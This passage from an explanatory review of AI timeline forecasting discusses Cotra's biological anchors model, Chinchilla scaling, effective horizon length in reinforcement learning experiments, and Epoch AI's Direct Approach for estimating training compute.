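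Even this may overstate how much the Chinchilla result matters. After looking again at Part 2, nostalgebraist pointed out that Cotra's broad range for α already gave substantial probability to values of 1 and above, and concluded that the result was "less relevant than I had thought". Someone who now takes α to be 1 should still raise the central estimate, but 4.4 times is about 0.6 orders of magnitude, and each of Cotra's three horizon ranges spans three orders of magnitude.

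### Why a better training method gave a later date

Putting Chinchilla's new exponent into Cotra's formula gives a later date for transformative AI. The date should be earlier, because DeepMind got a better model for the same compute, and a forecaster should therefore expect AI to reach a given level of ability sooner.

The new rule raises the compute needed to train a network of a given size but lowers the compute needed to reach a given performance. Under this rule, a network of Gopher's size, 280 billion parameters, needs four times as much data as Chinchilla, which already had four times as much as Gopher. Training it therefore takes about sixteen times Gopher's compute. Matching Gopher's performance, however, takes less compute than Gopher used.

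Cotra's forecast takes the size of the network from the brain, so a discovery that lets smaller networks do more doesn't change the size her formula starts from. If the discovery also raises the best ratio of data to parameters, the formula's estimate of training compute goes up. Nostalgebraist therefore thought that Chinchilla ought to shorten actual timelines while lengthening the one in Cotra's report.

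Readers argued over this in the replies to Cotra's update. One objected that the old training method still worked as well as before, so finding a better one could only bring AI closer. Another answered that a more efficient method helps a developer aiming for a particular loss. But if the brain was trained roughly optimally, this reader argued, matching it with a network of the same size takes the optimal amount of data, and Chinchilla had just raised the estimate of that amount.

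The assumption that brains are trained optimally is doubtful. As one reader noted, an animal can double its data only by living twice as long or taking in twice as much per second, and both are hard. Evolution may have built larger brains to make up for the shortage, in which case a much smaller network with far more data could match a person. One objection in the replies was that a larger network learns faster from the same new data, which may be the ability that matters most for general AI. Another was that if evolution counts as part of the brain's training, the brain has had an enormous amount of data, which reverses the argument.

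Cotra's model accounts for efficiency gains through a yearly fall in the compute required, driven by algorithmic progress. Hilton doubted that Chinchilla amounted to several years of progress beyond what people already expected, so he thought it affected actual timelines much less than it affected the formula. But because Cotra's assumed trend for algorithmic progress was already too slow, a user who raised α in 2022 without changing that trend would have made the forecast worse. Cotra counted the need for more data as a reason for a later date, but thought her reasons for an earlier date were much stronger.

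### What developers do now

Since Chinchilla, developers have mostly stopped using a fixed ratio of data to parameters. Meta trained the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 (2024) on the same roughly 15 trillion tokens, and the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on slightly more. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 (2025), which has a trillion parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens.

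| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Cotra's formula, data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 | 1.7 trillion |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.8 trillion |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 0.14 trillion |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 210 | 0.8 trillion |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 3.3 trillion |
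| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 15 | 7 trillion |

Across Meta's three models, the exponent is close to zero. This is consistent with Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, which minimises training compute and leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. A company with millions of users saves money by training a small model far past the rule's optimum, because a small model is cheaper to run. The amount of good text available also limits the training data, whatever the size of the network.

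Kimi K2 uses only about 32 billion of its parameters for each token, so it had 15 training tokens per parameter overall but nearly 500 per parameter in use at a time. It averages less than 0.1 FLOP per parameter per forward pass, far below the range Cotra assumed. A brain-sized network of this design would therefore have far more than 3e14 parameters, and her formula would give a correspondingly larger data requirement.

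The brain-sized network would also need far more text than is available. Cotra's 6.5e14 data points are more than 40 times the number of tokens Meta used, and with α at 1 the multiple is closer to 200. Dewey thought that simulations, or models playing against copies of themselves, could supply the rest, though self-play may take more compute per data point.

Developers have since moved in that direction. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) judges that OpenAI probably did not build GPT-5 on a substantially better pretrained model (one trained to predict text). It takes this as some evidence that OpenAI saw weak returns from further pretraining compared with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is trained to repeat what succeeded. The training data in reinforcement learning are the model's own attempts, so counting tokens of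 text misses a growing part of training.

A power law in network size may still hold there. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* reports that the compute needed in reinforcement learning grows with network size at a similar exponent, but that the multiplier, the counterpart of K, can vary a lot between training environments.

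## What is the effective horizon length, and what have experiments shown about it?

Some tasks need far more training data than others, even for networks of the same size. Cotra accounts for the difference with the effective horizon length H, the number of subjective seconds of experience each data point must contain.

For next-word prediction, H is under a second. The model predicts a word, the text supplies the right one, and the training program can adjust the parameters immediately.

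Cotra's example of a somewhat longer horizon is a model that answers customer service calls. A developer would train it on web text, then on transcripts of real calls, and finally on ratings from customers or supervisors. The model is rated only when the call ends, so H could be as long as a call, perhaps a few minutes. Cotra expects it to be much shorter, because learning to produce sensible English is probably a large part of the training and a good reply often depends only on what the customer has just said.

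Training a model to learn new video games as quickly as a person requires a horizon of an hour or more, because the model has to play an unfamiliar game for that long to show whether a change made it a better learner. Cotra also uses this example to test the genome anchor.

Cotra's short, medium and long horizon ranges run from 1 to 1e3, 1e3 to 1e6 and 1e6 to 1e9 subjective seconds. She calls the boundaries somewhat arbitrary. Her text gives 8.8 hours as the start of the long range, but this is probably a mistake, because the range must start at 1e6 seconds to have the one-year median she states.

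Training compute in her formula is proportional to H, so going from the middle of the short range to the middle of the long one multiplies it by a million. That accounts for six of the seven orders of magnitude between her medians of 1e31 and 1e38 FLOP. At the rates she assumes for chips, algorithms and budgets, closing a gap of seven orders of magnitude would take roughly 18 to 30 years. Raising α from 0.8 to 1 adds at most three years.

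### Why the horizon might be long

Cotra argues for long horizons because she thinks a transformative model must learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. To speed up economic growth tenfold, it would have to replace workers across much of the economy or do the hardest parts of scientific research. Either way, it would face situations its training data did not cover.

Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts parameters a little after each batch of examples and learns far more slowly than people do. Professional StarCraft players reach their level after a few years, whereas AlphaStar needed thousands of lifetimes of play. People can reason about what new information implies, but gradient descent applies the same simple rule to every example. Researchers have used it for decades without making it much more data-efficient, and Cotra doubts that they will write a rule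 by hand that matches human learning.

Cotra expects them to rely on meta-learning instead, where gradient descent searches for a network that has its own, faster way of learning. Evolution seems to have done something similar. Mice and crows can learn tricks their ancestors never needed, and dogs learn over months to guide blind people or herd sheep. She infers that natural selection tuned the wiring, attention and motivation of animal brains for learning over hundreds of millions of generations.

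In evolution, a difference in learning ability took about a generation to affect selection. Engineers comparing two nearly identical models may likewise have to let each one learn for months or years of subjective time to find out which learns better.

Cotra pictures many copies of a model competing and cooperating in simulated worlds for subjective years at a time. Alternatively, a model might spend a few subjective years trying to prove a theorem before a person judged the attempt. In both cases, the models would have to run much faster than human speed, or training would take too long in real time.

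In 2020 there was no strong demonstration of a model meta-learning a skill that takes a person several minutes to acquire. Cotra thought this fitted her view, since the models were small and their horizons short. It fits other explanations just as well, such as researchers not having tried very hard. The step from evolution to engineering is also open to question, because evolution's only measure of success was the number of surviving offspring, whereas an engineer can look at intermediate results.

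### Why it might be short

Human raters can reward a model's actions without waiting to see their long-term results, just as parents praise children for brushing their teeth. A model can also learn far-sighted habits by imitating experts one short step at a time. Human rating helps most if a small network can learn to predict the raters' judgements, because developers can then use it to score far more work than people could.

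Many long decisions also consist of short steps. Someone who has decided to sell a company can usually explain why through a chain of reasons, each quick to follow. Developers could train a model on single steps, let it combine many steps to reach a decision, and then train it to reach the same decision directly. DeepMind trained AlphaZero, its board-game program, in essentially this way, by having it imitate the results of its own search.

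Some skills may transfer from short tasks to long ones without special effort. Cotra expects that a large enough network trained on arithmetic with numbers of increasing length would eventually handle much longer numbers, because the simplest way to do well is to learn the rules. Other long-horizon skills may be simple enough that a few examples are enough to learn them. A game of Dota 2 lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI Five played strongly after training with a horizon of about two minutes, because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

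Some valuable work also comes in short episodes. A venture capitalist spends hours or days on each new company, so a model could learn that part of the job without learning to maintain professional relationships for years. In other tasks, the model needs to act only at the beginning, and a simulation can then run without it until the result is clear. Cotra expects simulations to use much less compute than the model itself.

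She thinks developers will need years of engineering to exploit all this, so a horizon of a few minutes is more plausible in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. She notes that a more accurate model would raise the probability of short horizons over time. Her model includes no such shift beyond whatever is part of its general trend in algorithmic progress, so its dates are too late if researchers have been shortening horizons faster than that trend allows.

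### Averaging over many horizons

In a real training run, a model learns skills with many horizon lengths. A language model learns grammar from passages of a few words, and learns to keep characters consistent from whole novels. H in the formula is an average over all the data points, so a small share of very long ones can dominate it. If 1% of the data points lasted 32 years each and the rest had negligible length, the average would still be about four months.

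Cotra has heard three views of how the mixture might turn out. One is that nearly all the difficulty lies in learning to predict text and other data, and the rest follows with little extra training. Another is that 1% or 10% of the data has to teach long-horizon skills, which then take up nearly all the training compute. The third is in between, and she gives a simple model of it.

In this decay model, horizons increase by factors of ten from 1 second to 1e9 seconds. A fraction q of the data points goes to the shortest horizon, the same fraction of the remainder goes to the next, and so on, with the longest horizon taking whatever is left. A high q means that short-horizon skills transfer well to longer horizons, so each longer horizon needs few data points of its own.

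With q at 0.8, 80% of data points last one second, 16% last ten seconds and 3.2% last a hundred seconds. Each step up has a fifth as many data points, each ten times as long, so it adds twice as much to the average as the step before. The first nine steps add up to about 409 seconds. The longest horizon has only one data point in two million but adds another 512 seconds, bringing the average to 921 seconds, or about 15 minutes. With q at 0.2, each step adds eight times as much as the one before, and the average is about 4.4 years.

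| q | Average horizon | Range | Formula with central values, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 seconds | Short | 6e31 |
| 0.8 | 15 minutes | Short | 6e33 |
| 0.7 | 7 hours | Medium | 2e35 |
| 0.5 | 25 days | Long | 1e37 |
| 0.2 | 4.4 years | Long | 9e38 |

Cotra gives the results for 0.8 and 0.2, and the other rows follow from the same rule. Moving q from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the average from seconds to weeks. Nobody knows how to measure q for a transformative model.

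Even in the 15-minute case, one in two million of Cotra's 6.5e14 data points is 32 years long, which makes more than 300 million such data points. Anyone who finds that absurd would have to choose a higher q or drop the longest timescales from the model.

Cotra at first favoured the view that long-horizon training dominates, but ended up very uncertain. Different intuitions on this question seemed to be an important reason why the people she talked to disagreed about when transformative AI would arrive.

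### Testing the horizon in reinforcement learning

*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) is the most direct test of Cotra's assumption, and it discusses the biological anchors report by name. The three researchers, who worked at OpenAI, trained networks of many sizes on three simple video games, a one-against-one version of Dota 2, and a toy task of labeling pictures of handwritten digits.

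Game scores are awkward to fit with a scaling law. In StarPilot, one of the three video games, a player gets a point for each enemy destroyed and ten for finishing the level. Reaching an average of 5 or 10 takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but reaching 15 or 20 takes little more, so the score climbs unevenly during training. Hilton and colleagues replaced the score with a measure they call intrinsic performance, the least compute needed to train a network of any size in the same family to that score.

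Measured this way, performance depended on network size and the amount of play according to almost the same formula that Kaplan and colleagues had fitted to language models. The best network size for a given compute budget grew as the budget raised to a power between 0.40 and 0.65 in the video games, about 0.76 in Dota 2, and between 0.66 and 0.80 in the digit task. The Chinchilla study had found a power of about 0.5 for language models.

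Compute is roughly network size times data, so an exponent of 0.5 means that data grows in proportion to network size, which is an α of 1. Exponents of 0.4 and 0.8 correspond to α values of 1.5 and 0.25. Cotra's α of 0.8 is well inside that range, but so is nearly every other proposed value. Hilton and colleagues do not trust their exact figures, because they took snapshots of single long runs instead of tuning a separate run for each budget. They think a more careful measurement might give an exponent of about 0.5 everywhere.

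The multiplier varied much more than any such error could explain. A network needed about 2,000 times as much training to use its compute efficiently on Dota 2 as a network of the same size did on the digit task, even though the exponents were close. Earlier research on generative models had found a factor of about 20 between small images and text.

Hilton and colleagues suspected that the horizon was behind these gaps. They tested this on the digit task because they could change its horizon and keep everything else the same. The model labels a digit, gets a point at once if it is right, and then sees a new digit unrelated to the last. The researchers changed a setting in the training algorithm so that it spread the credit for each point over roughly the last h labels. When h is 1, all the credit goes to the label that earned the point, but when h is 256, nearly all of it goes to unrelated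 labels. This misplaced credit adds noise, and averaging out the noise takes more data.

Their mathematical analysis predicted a simple relationship, which the experiments largely confirmed:

Data needed = a + b × h

Here a is the data the task would need if credit always went to the right action, and b × h is the extra data needed because of the noise. The fit was worse for large networks and short horizons. In some of those cases the data requirement even fell as the horizon grew, probably because of badly chosen training settings. Lengthening the horizon mostly raised the multiplier and had little effect on the exponent. The exponent did seem to drift, but the larger networks had not trained long enough at the longest horizons for a proper measurement.

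This supports the structure of Cotra's formula, in which tasks share an exponent and differ in a multiplier. It also suggests a correction, because she makes compute proportional to H, and in the experiment this holds only once b × h is much larger than a. If a were a thousand times b, raising h from 1 to 1,000 would only roughly double the data, while Cotra's formula would multiply the compute by a thousand. Hilton and colleagues say it is unclear whether a ever becomes negligible in realistic tasks, so her long-horizon estimates could be much too high.

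But they could also be too low, because the digit task leaves out much of what makes long tasks hard. It gives a reward at every step, and the model never has to explore to find one. Cotra meant H to cover sparse and noisy rewards as well as delayed ones, and Hilton and colleagues point out that these might change the exponent too. The longest horizon they tried was 256 steps, so the experiment covers a little over two orders of magnitude, while Cotra's ranges cover nine.

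Sparse rewards are a practical problem for language models. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) describes models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning before receiving a single reward for the final answer. The first mistake can come almost anywhere in the chain of reasoning, so it is hard to tell from the reward which step to change. Longer chains also make each round of training slower.

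### Is compute proportional to the horizon?

*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a post from research at Epoch AI, examines the assumption that compute grows in proportion to the horizon, with the same exponent on network size for every task. Balancing a pole on your hand gives feedback within a second, while running a company gives it after months or years. If the assumption holds, learning to run a company could take up to eight orders of magnitude more compute than learning to balance a pole.

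According to the post, theory weakly favours the assumption and the experiments are inconclusive. Even leading labs have got very different exponents from similar measurements, so finding a particular task's horizon by fitting scaling laws would be hard. Reasoning about the task instead probably overestimates the horizon. For example, people learning to run a company get a lot of useful feedback long before the annual results, but nobody knows how to divide the job into shorter parts or how much each part matters.

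The post concludes that refining the estimate of H is probably not worth the effort. It recommends keeping Cotra's wide ranges and leaning towards the short end, because researchers have already turned many long-horizon tasks into short-horizon learning problems. It also suggests splitting training into phases and estimating each with its own horizon, though its author had not tested this. For a language model, the phases might be pretraining, with a horizon of one token, and later training on human ratings, with a longer horizon.

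More data does not always make up for a longer horizon. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, studied offline reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a fixed record of behaviour without acting itself. They recorded up to a billion steps of data, a thousand times the usual amount, for each of four hard simulated robot tasks involving cubes, button puzzles and a maze. None of the four standard methods they tried could solve all the tasks, and all four failed completely at moving eight cubes. A network 35 times larger helped on some tasks but did not solve the cube task.

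Park and colleagues blame how most of these methods estimate an action's value. Each estimate builds on the one for the next step, so errors accumulate over a long horizon. They checked this with a simulated combination lock, in which the model must learn a fixed sequence of up to 4,096 choices. A method that updated its estimates from 64 steps ahead made much smaller errors than one that used the next step, even with a network of the default size. Looking further ahead or setting subgoals also helped on the robot tasks. Only a method combining both ideas made real progress on all four tasks, though it did not master them.

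In Cotra's formula, enough compute can always make up for a longer horizon. Park and colleagues' results suggest that this is not true for some methods, at least with any practical amount of compute. Developers can switch to a method that shortens the horizon, which makes this less of a problem for the forecast. Next-word prediction also avoids the problem, since the correct word comes from the text and not from another estimate.

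### Longer chains of reasoning

Two studies of language models measured how performance changes when a task has more steps. In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) chained together school maths problems so that each answer fed into the next question. The model, with about 3 billion parameters, solved 83% of the single problems. If its errors had been independent, it would have solved about 69% of the chains of two, but it solved 35%. It solved 3.6% of the chains of five.

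Training only on chains of five problems left the model slightly worse at them, because it almost never reached a right answer and so almost never got a reward. Motwani and colleagues then used a curriculum, starting with single problems and adding one link at a time. Accuracy on chains of five, the longest the model had practised, rose to only 9.8%, but the training carried over to much harder competition problems.

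They also used a simplified mathematical model to explain why the order matters. If the chance of getting through each step is fixed, the chance of finishing the chain shrinks exponentially with its length, so the number of attempts needed for a useful training signal grows exponentially. A curriculum keeps the chance of success high at each stage, so the data requirement grows only polynomially. In further experiments, they found that a model could do about as well with fewer long examples and more short ones if it trained for longer. This matters for forecasting because long examples are often more expensive to collect.

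Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, measured more precisely how much more training a model needs to learn deeper proofs. They generated logic puzzles in which a model has to work out which of four statements follows from a list of facts, and varied both the number of steps in the proof (its depth) and the kinds of rule. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model until it got 90% right and counted the training steps. The count grew as a power of the depth, which fitted the results better than exponential growth.

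| Rules in the puzzles | Depths used in training | Exponent | Cost of a tenfold greater depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| "If-then" only | All depths mixed | 1.05 | 11 times |
| With "and" | Gradually deeper | 1.33 | 21 times |
| With "and" | All depths mixed | 1.70 | 50 times |
| With "and" | Hardest only | 2.36 | 230 times |
| All rules, including "for all" | Gradually deeper | 2.30 | 200 times |
| All rules, including "for all" | All depths mixed | 2.60 | 400 times |

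The last column extends the fitted exponents to a factor of ten. Cotra's formula corresponds to an exponent of 1, which is close to the exponent for the simplest puzzles and far below that for the richest. If real tasks resemble the richest puzzles, her formula considerably understates the training that long horizons require. The comparison is loose, though, because proof depth is not measured in subjective seconds.

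The results also show a limit to how far training on short tasks generalizes to longer ones. The models trained on the deepest puzzles could handle somewhat deeper ones, but at about three times the training depth they did no better than guessing. Going from a horizon of 17 minutes to one of a year would take about nine threefold increases, each with some further training.

Both studies used small models and artificial problems. They still cast doubt on treating H as a fixed property of a task, because the amount of training needed to learn the same final task depended heavily on the order in which the model was trained on easier versions of it.

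### How far the laws extrapolate

Cotra also assumes that some scaling law will hold for whatever environment produces a transformative model. The best evidence for predictable scaling in reinforcement learning comes from Google DeepMind's *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fitted scaling laws to small training runs in StarPilot and in Craftax, a more complex exploration game, then checked the predictions against runs with 10 and 100 times the compute.

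The predictions held up well. In runs ten times larger, the predicted best network size was 31% too high in StarPilot and 3% too high in Craftax. Zheng and colleagues measured performance with a version of chess Elo ratings, comparing models by how often one outscored another on the same levels. At a hundred times the compute, the ratings were about 80 points below the prediction, equivalent to an error of 11 percentage points in the win rate. The large Craftax run scored 54.0%, against a previous best of 20.6%. The best network size grew in proportion to compute raised to the power of 0.44 and 0.43 in the two games, which implies an α of about 1.3, well above Cotra's 0.8.

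But in Craftax, the law broke down over part of the range. A larger network did better than a smaller one at 1e14 FLOP, worse at 3e14, and better again at 1e15. Zheng and colleagues think this happened because the models first learned to fight enemies, then gave up fighting as they learned to enter a dungeon, which earned more reward. Swapping one skill for another did not require extra capacity, and the smaller network could see more data for the same compute. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a single law may not apply to every environment.

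Nobody has built the environment in which Cotra's long-horizon model would train, so nobody can check it for reversals like this one. She also extrapolates to a short-horizon median eight orders of magnitude above AlphaStar's training compute, while Zheng and colleagues tested their laws over only two orders of magnitude. The tested range is shorter still for language models. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that formulas predicting performance from reinforcement learning compute were very reliable in mathematics up to about twice the compute used to fit them, but less reliable in coding and planning.

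### What today's models imply

Developers now train language models on a mixture of horizons. Pretraining has a horizon of one token, while reinforcement learning on reasoning problems gives a reward after thousands of tokens. A person would take about 15 minutes to read 3,000 tokens and about 50 minutes to read 10,000, which puts data points of that length close to the boundary between the short and medium ranges on Cotra's scale. The effective horizon length could be lower if the model learns something from shorter stretches of the reasoning.

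Models trained like this can complete very long tasks. The usual measure is the "time horizon" from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. This is different from H. A METR researcher explains in a note on the measure's limitations, published by METR (2026), that it is the amount of sequential human labour a model can replace with a 50% success rate, not how long the model can work on its own. The time horizon rose about sixfold in the nine months after METR introduced the measure.

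METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a trained model can manage by how long they would take a person, whereas H measures how much experience each data point must contain during training, in the model's subjective time. Training with an H of seconds can therefore produce a model with a time horizon of hours. A sixfold rise in METR's figure does not mean that H has risen sixfold, so it is no reason to multiply the training compute in Cotra's formula by six.

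Models trained mostly on short horizons can do long tasks, which favours the machine-learning arguments over the biological one. If every increase in task length needed a matching increase in the length of the data points, models trained mostly to predict the next token should have been useless at work that takes people hours. Cotra's *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* already gave the potential for short-horizon training as one reason to expect transformative AI sooner.

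Tasks that are easy to check may overstate what models can do more generally. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the time horizon for one class of easily checked software tasks is around 20 times longer than on METR's task set, and could be over 100 times longer. The post's author had expected a factor of about four. On such tasks, a model can test its software as it goes, which breaks a long job into short steps with feedback after each one, and developers can train it with clear rewards.

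Managers of companies and research programmes get much less of that kind of feedback. Cotra's biological argument was also about learning unfamiliar skills over months, and a model can finish a month-long software project without learning that way. The evidence is a good reason to move weight from long horizons to short and medium ones, but someone who thinks transformative AI must learn on the job as people do can reasonably keep some weight on horizons of months or years.

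## How do top-down estimates work, and what do they borrow from humans and brains?

Cotra considered a simpler way to estimate the compute requirement: extending the trend in AI models' performance until it reached a transformative level. She dropped it because it was unclear which measure of performance to extend. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, proposed using prediction loss, which training reduces and scaling laws describe. Their method, the Direct Approach, needs no estimate of the brain's speed, but it does need a standard taken from people for when a model is good enough.

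### From prediction loss to a judge's verdict

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 1% gives 4.6. Researchers average the loss over a large sample of human text.

Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because nobody can foresee every word. This unavoidable minimum is the entropy of the text. Any loss above it is excess loss, which statisticians call the KL divergence:

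Loss = entropy of human text + excess loss

Excess loss also determines how quickly an ideal judge could tell the model's writing from a person's. Suppose the judge knows how likely a person and the model each are to write any given next token, starts out undecided, and reads one token at a time. If a person would write a token 4% of the time at that point and the model 2% of the time, seeing it doubles the odds that the author is a person. On average, each token a person writes raises the logarithm of those odds by the excess loss.

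The statistician Abraham Wald worked out in 1945 how long such a test lasts. If the judge stops at 90% confidence, the odds are 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is 2.20. One test in ten ends with the wrong answer, so the average evidence at the end is 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20, or 1.76. Dividing by the evidence per token gives the length of the test:

Tokens an ideal judge needs = 1.76 ÷ excess loss

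Halving the excess loss doubles the amount of text the judge has to read. Under DeepMind's published scaling law, Chinchilla's excess loss is about 0.25, so an ideal judge would need to read about seven tokens.

Barnett and Besiroglu assume that human judges reach the same conclusions as the ideal judge but more slowly, by a constant factor they call the slowdown. With a slowdown of 53, the median of their estimates, a person would need about 380 tokens of Chinchilla's writing, or roughly 280 words, to reach the ideal judge's conclusion. The formula gives the same result, on average, if people notice only one fifty-third of the evidence.

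Wald's test was designed for independent samples, but each token depends on the ones before it. To apply his result to language, Barnett and Besiroglu assume that language is stationary (its statistics do not change over time) and ergodic (a long enough sample represents the whole). They acknowledge that neither assumption is strictly true.

### From a text length to training compute

The next step is to choose a length of text. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a model can do a task as well as a person if telling the two apart would take a judge more text than the task involves. In their chess example, a grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to tell a program from another grandmaster. Few games last that long, so the program probably plays at about grandmaster level.

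For transformative AI, they use scientific research as the task and base the length on a scientific paper. Epoch AI puts the average paper at 5,600 tokens (8.4 pages of 500 words). A longer text or a sharper judge lowers the excess loss the model is allowed:

Allowed excess loss = 1.76 × slowdown ÷ text length

For a 5,600-token paper and a slowdown of 53, this is 0.017 per token, about a fifteenth of Chinchilla's.

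The scaling law then gives the compute. In the version that Hoffmann and colleagues published, a model with N parameters and D training tokens has this loss:

Loss = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

Barnett and Besiroglu treat the constant 1.69 as the entropy of the text, so the other two terms are the excess loss. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, written C below. For a given C, these values minimise the loss:

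N = 1.34 × (C ÷ 6)^0.45

D = 0.75 × (C ÷ 6)^0.55

(The general formula printed in the paper lacks an exponent on the first constant, which these values include.) Putting them back into the loss and solving for C gives the whole method in one line:

Training FLOP ≈ (610 × text length ÷ slowdown)^6.5

For the 5,600-token paper, the estimated training compute is about 2e31 FLOP. The network would have about 8e13 parameters, a quarter as many as Cotra's brain-sized network, and would train on 4e16 tokens, about 2,700 times as much text as Meta used for Llama 3.

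The exponent of 6.5 makes the result extremely sensitive to both human inputs. For example, text ten times as long requires about three million times the compute. The table gives the formula's results for several choices.

| Text length, tokens | Slowdown | Allowed excess loss | Training compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,600 | 290 | 0.091 | 3e26 |
| 5,600 | 53 | 0.017 | 2e31 |
| 5,600 | 10 | 0.0031 | 1e36 |
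| 5,600 | 1 (ideal judge) | 0.00031 | 4e42 |
| 21,000 | 53 | 0.0044 | 1e35 |
| 56,000 | 53 | 0.0017 | 7e37 |

The scaling law matters too. With the constants from Epoch AI's 2024 refit of the Chinchilla data, the 5,600-token paper needs only about 1e29 FLOP, at least a hundred times less. Convergence Analysis ran the Direct Approach's published code with both sets of constants, and the median requirement fell from 1e36 to 1e34 FLOP. The median date moved from 2054 to 2044. (That code uses somewhat different inputs from Epoch AI's interactive model, so its dates are later.)

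### Why the result is an upper bound

A model that nobody can tell from a good scientist must be about as good as one, because any weakness would reveal the difference. But an AI could transform research without writing like a scientist, just as a Go program can beat every human player while playing moves no human would choose. Copying people closely is one way to reach human-level performance, and developers may find others that need less compute. The compute needed to copy people is therefore meant as an upper bound on the compute needed to match their performance.

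Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who reviewed the method for Epoch AI, describes its output in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) as a conditional forecast of an upper bound. It assumes that scaling laws continue to hold and that the simplifying assumptions do not introduce much error. Sempere thought Epoch's paper should have made this clearer.

If the condition fails, the true requirement could exceed the ceiling. Hoffmann and colleagues measured their scaling law on general internet text, and scientific writing may be harder to learn. In Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023), Barnett suggests adding about two orders of magnitude of compute to correct for this. He notes that scaling exponents look similar across different kinds of data, while the multipliers often differ a lot.

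Because this estimate is an upper bound, Epoch AI lowered it to get a best guess for its interactive model. It judged that the bound was probably no more than a few orders of magnitude too high, and shrank each estimate's distance from 1e25 FLOP to five-sevenths of its original value on a logarithmic scale. An estimate of 1e35 FLOP becomes roughly 1e32. This correction is a judgement about how much easier other methods might be, and the scaling law is not evidence for it.

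### The results

When Barnett announced the method in early 2023, his central estimate was between 1e30 and 1e35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and he thought 1e40 was a reasonable hard upper limit. By May he thought fewer than 1e35 FLOP would likely be enough to train a model whose writing would stay roughly indistinguishable from a person's for longer than an average paper. His own distribution for transformative AI was centred on about 1e32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude.

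The formal distribution in the paper is much wider. Barnett and Besiroglu polled Epoch AI's staff on both human inputs. The middle 70% of the resulting distributions runs from about 10 to 290 for the slowdown and from about 3,100 to 142,000 tokens for the text length. Combining the two in the formula gives an 80% interval roughly 18 orders of magnitude wide, before adjusting for the fact that transformative AI had not yet arrived. Barnett and Besiroglu criticise Cotra's distribution for covering more than 20 orders of magnitude, so theirs is not much more precise. The advantage they claim for it is that experiments could narrow it.

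In May 2023 Epoch AI released an interactive model that combined these requirements with projections of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress, much as Cotra had. Its default inputs gave a median year of 2036 for transformative AI and a 70% chance by 2050, according to a comparison by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute. Epoch AI presented this as an extrapolation of trends, not as its staff's overall view. Barnett's own median, allowing for regulation and other delays, was about 2045.

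The default result has since moved earlier. In July 2023 Epoch AI added the five-sevenths correction, and in October it raised its estimates of how fast spending was growing and algorithms were improving. In 2024 Convergence Analysis found a median of 2033, and Epoch AI's page now gives 2029, with a 57% chance by 2030.

Hadshar and the institute also tested how much the 2036 date depended on the projections by substituting forecasts from a 2022 tournament. In it, 169 people, about half of them forecasters with strong track records, had predicted spending on training and progress in algorithms. The median moved to 2065 with those forecasters' figures and to 2052 with those of the tournament's experts.

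Spending growth made the biggest difference, closely followed by the rate of algorithmic progress. The forecasters with strong records expected spending to grow by 6% to 11% a year, compared with Epoch AI's 34% to 91%. The gap widened when Epoch AI raised its range in October 2023.

The same forecasters put the chance of transformative AI by 2070 at 3.75%, while the model gave 53% when run with their inputs. The two figures use somewhat different definitions, but that doesn't explain such a large gap. The forecasters presumably did not accept the model's compute requirement, or did not think that enough compute would produce transformative AI.

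### What the estimate takes from people

The slowdown and the text length are both guesses about people from an internal poll. Convergence Analysis changed them one at a time in the interactive model, starting from the 2033 median. Narrowing the 80% range for the slowdown from 6.6–433 to 5–100 moved the median to 2039. Assuming people are only two to five times slower than an ideal judge moved it to 2076. Making the text ten times longer, roughly ten papers instead of one, moved it to 2057.

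Barnett and Besiroglu propose measuring the slowdown by showing volunteers a text one word at a time and asking them to stop when they are 90% sure whether a person or a model wrote it. The volunteers would practise until they were skilled, and would earn rewards for speed and good calibration. The slowdown is the number of words they need divided by the number an ideal judge would need. Repeating the test with different models would show whether the slowdown is constant.

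Sempere doubts that it is. People who knew they were slow to draw conclusions could correct for it and update faster. People also make mistakes, sometimes reading evidence for one author as evidence for the other. And a model might write almost perfectly but occasionally make an error that shows it isn't human, as image generators did with badly drawn hands. Sempere still considers these approximations reasonable and calls the approach elegant.

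The text length is much harder to measure because it represents how much connected thinking a transformative task requires. Barnett and Besiroglu suggest starting with tasks AI has already mastered, such as noughts and crosses, chess and Go. Researchers could compare the compute the method predicts for each game with the compute developers actually used. The paper did not include such a test.

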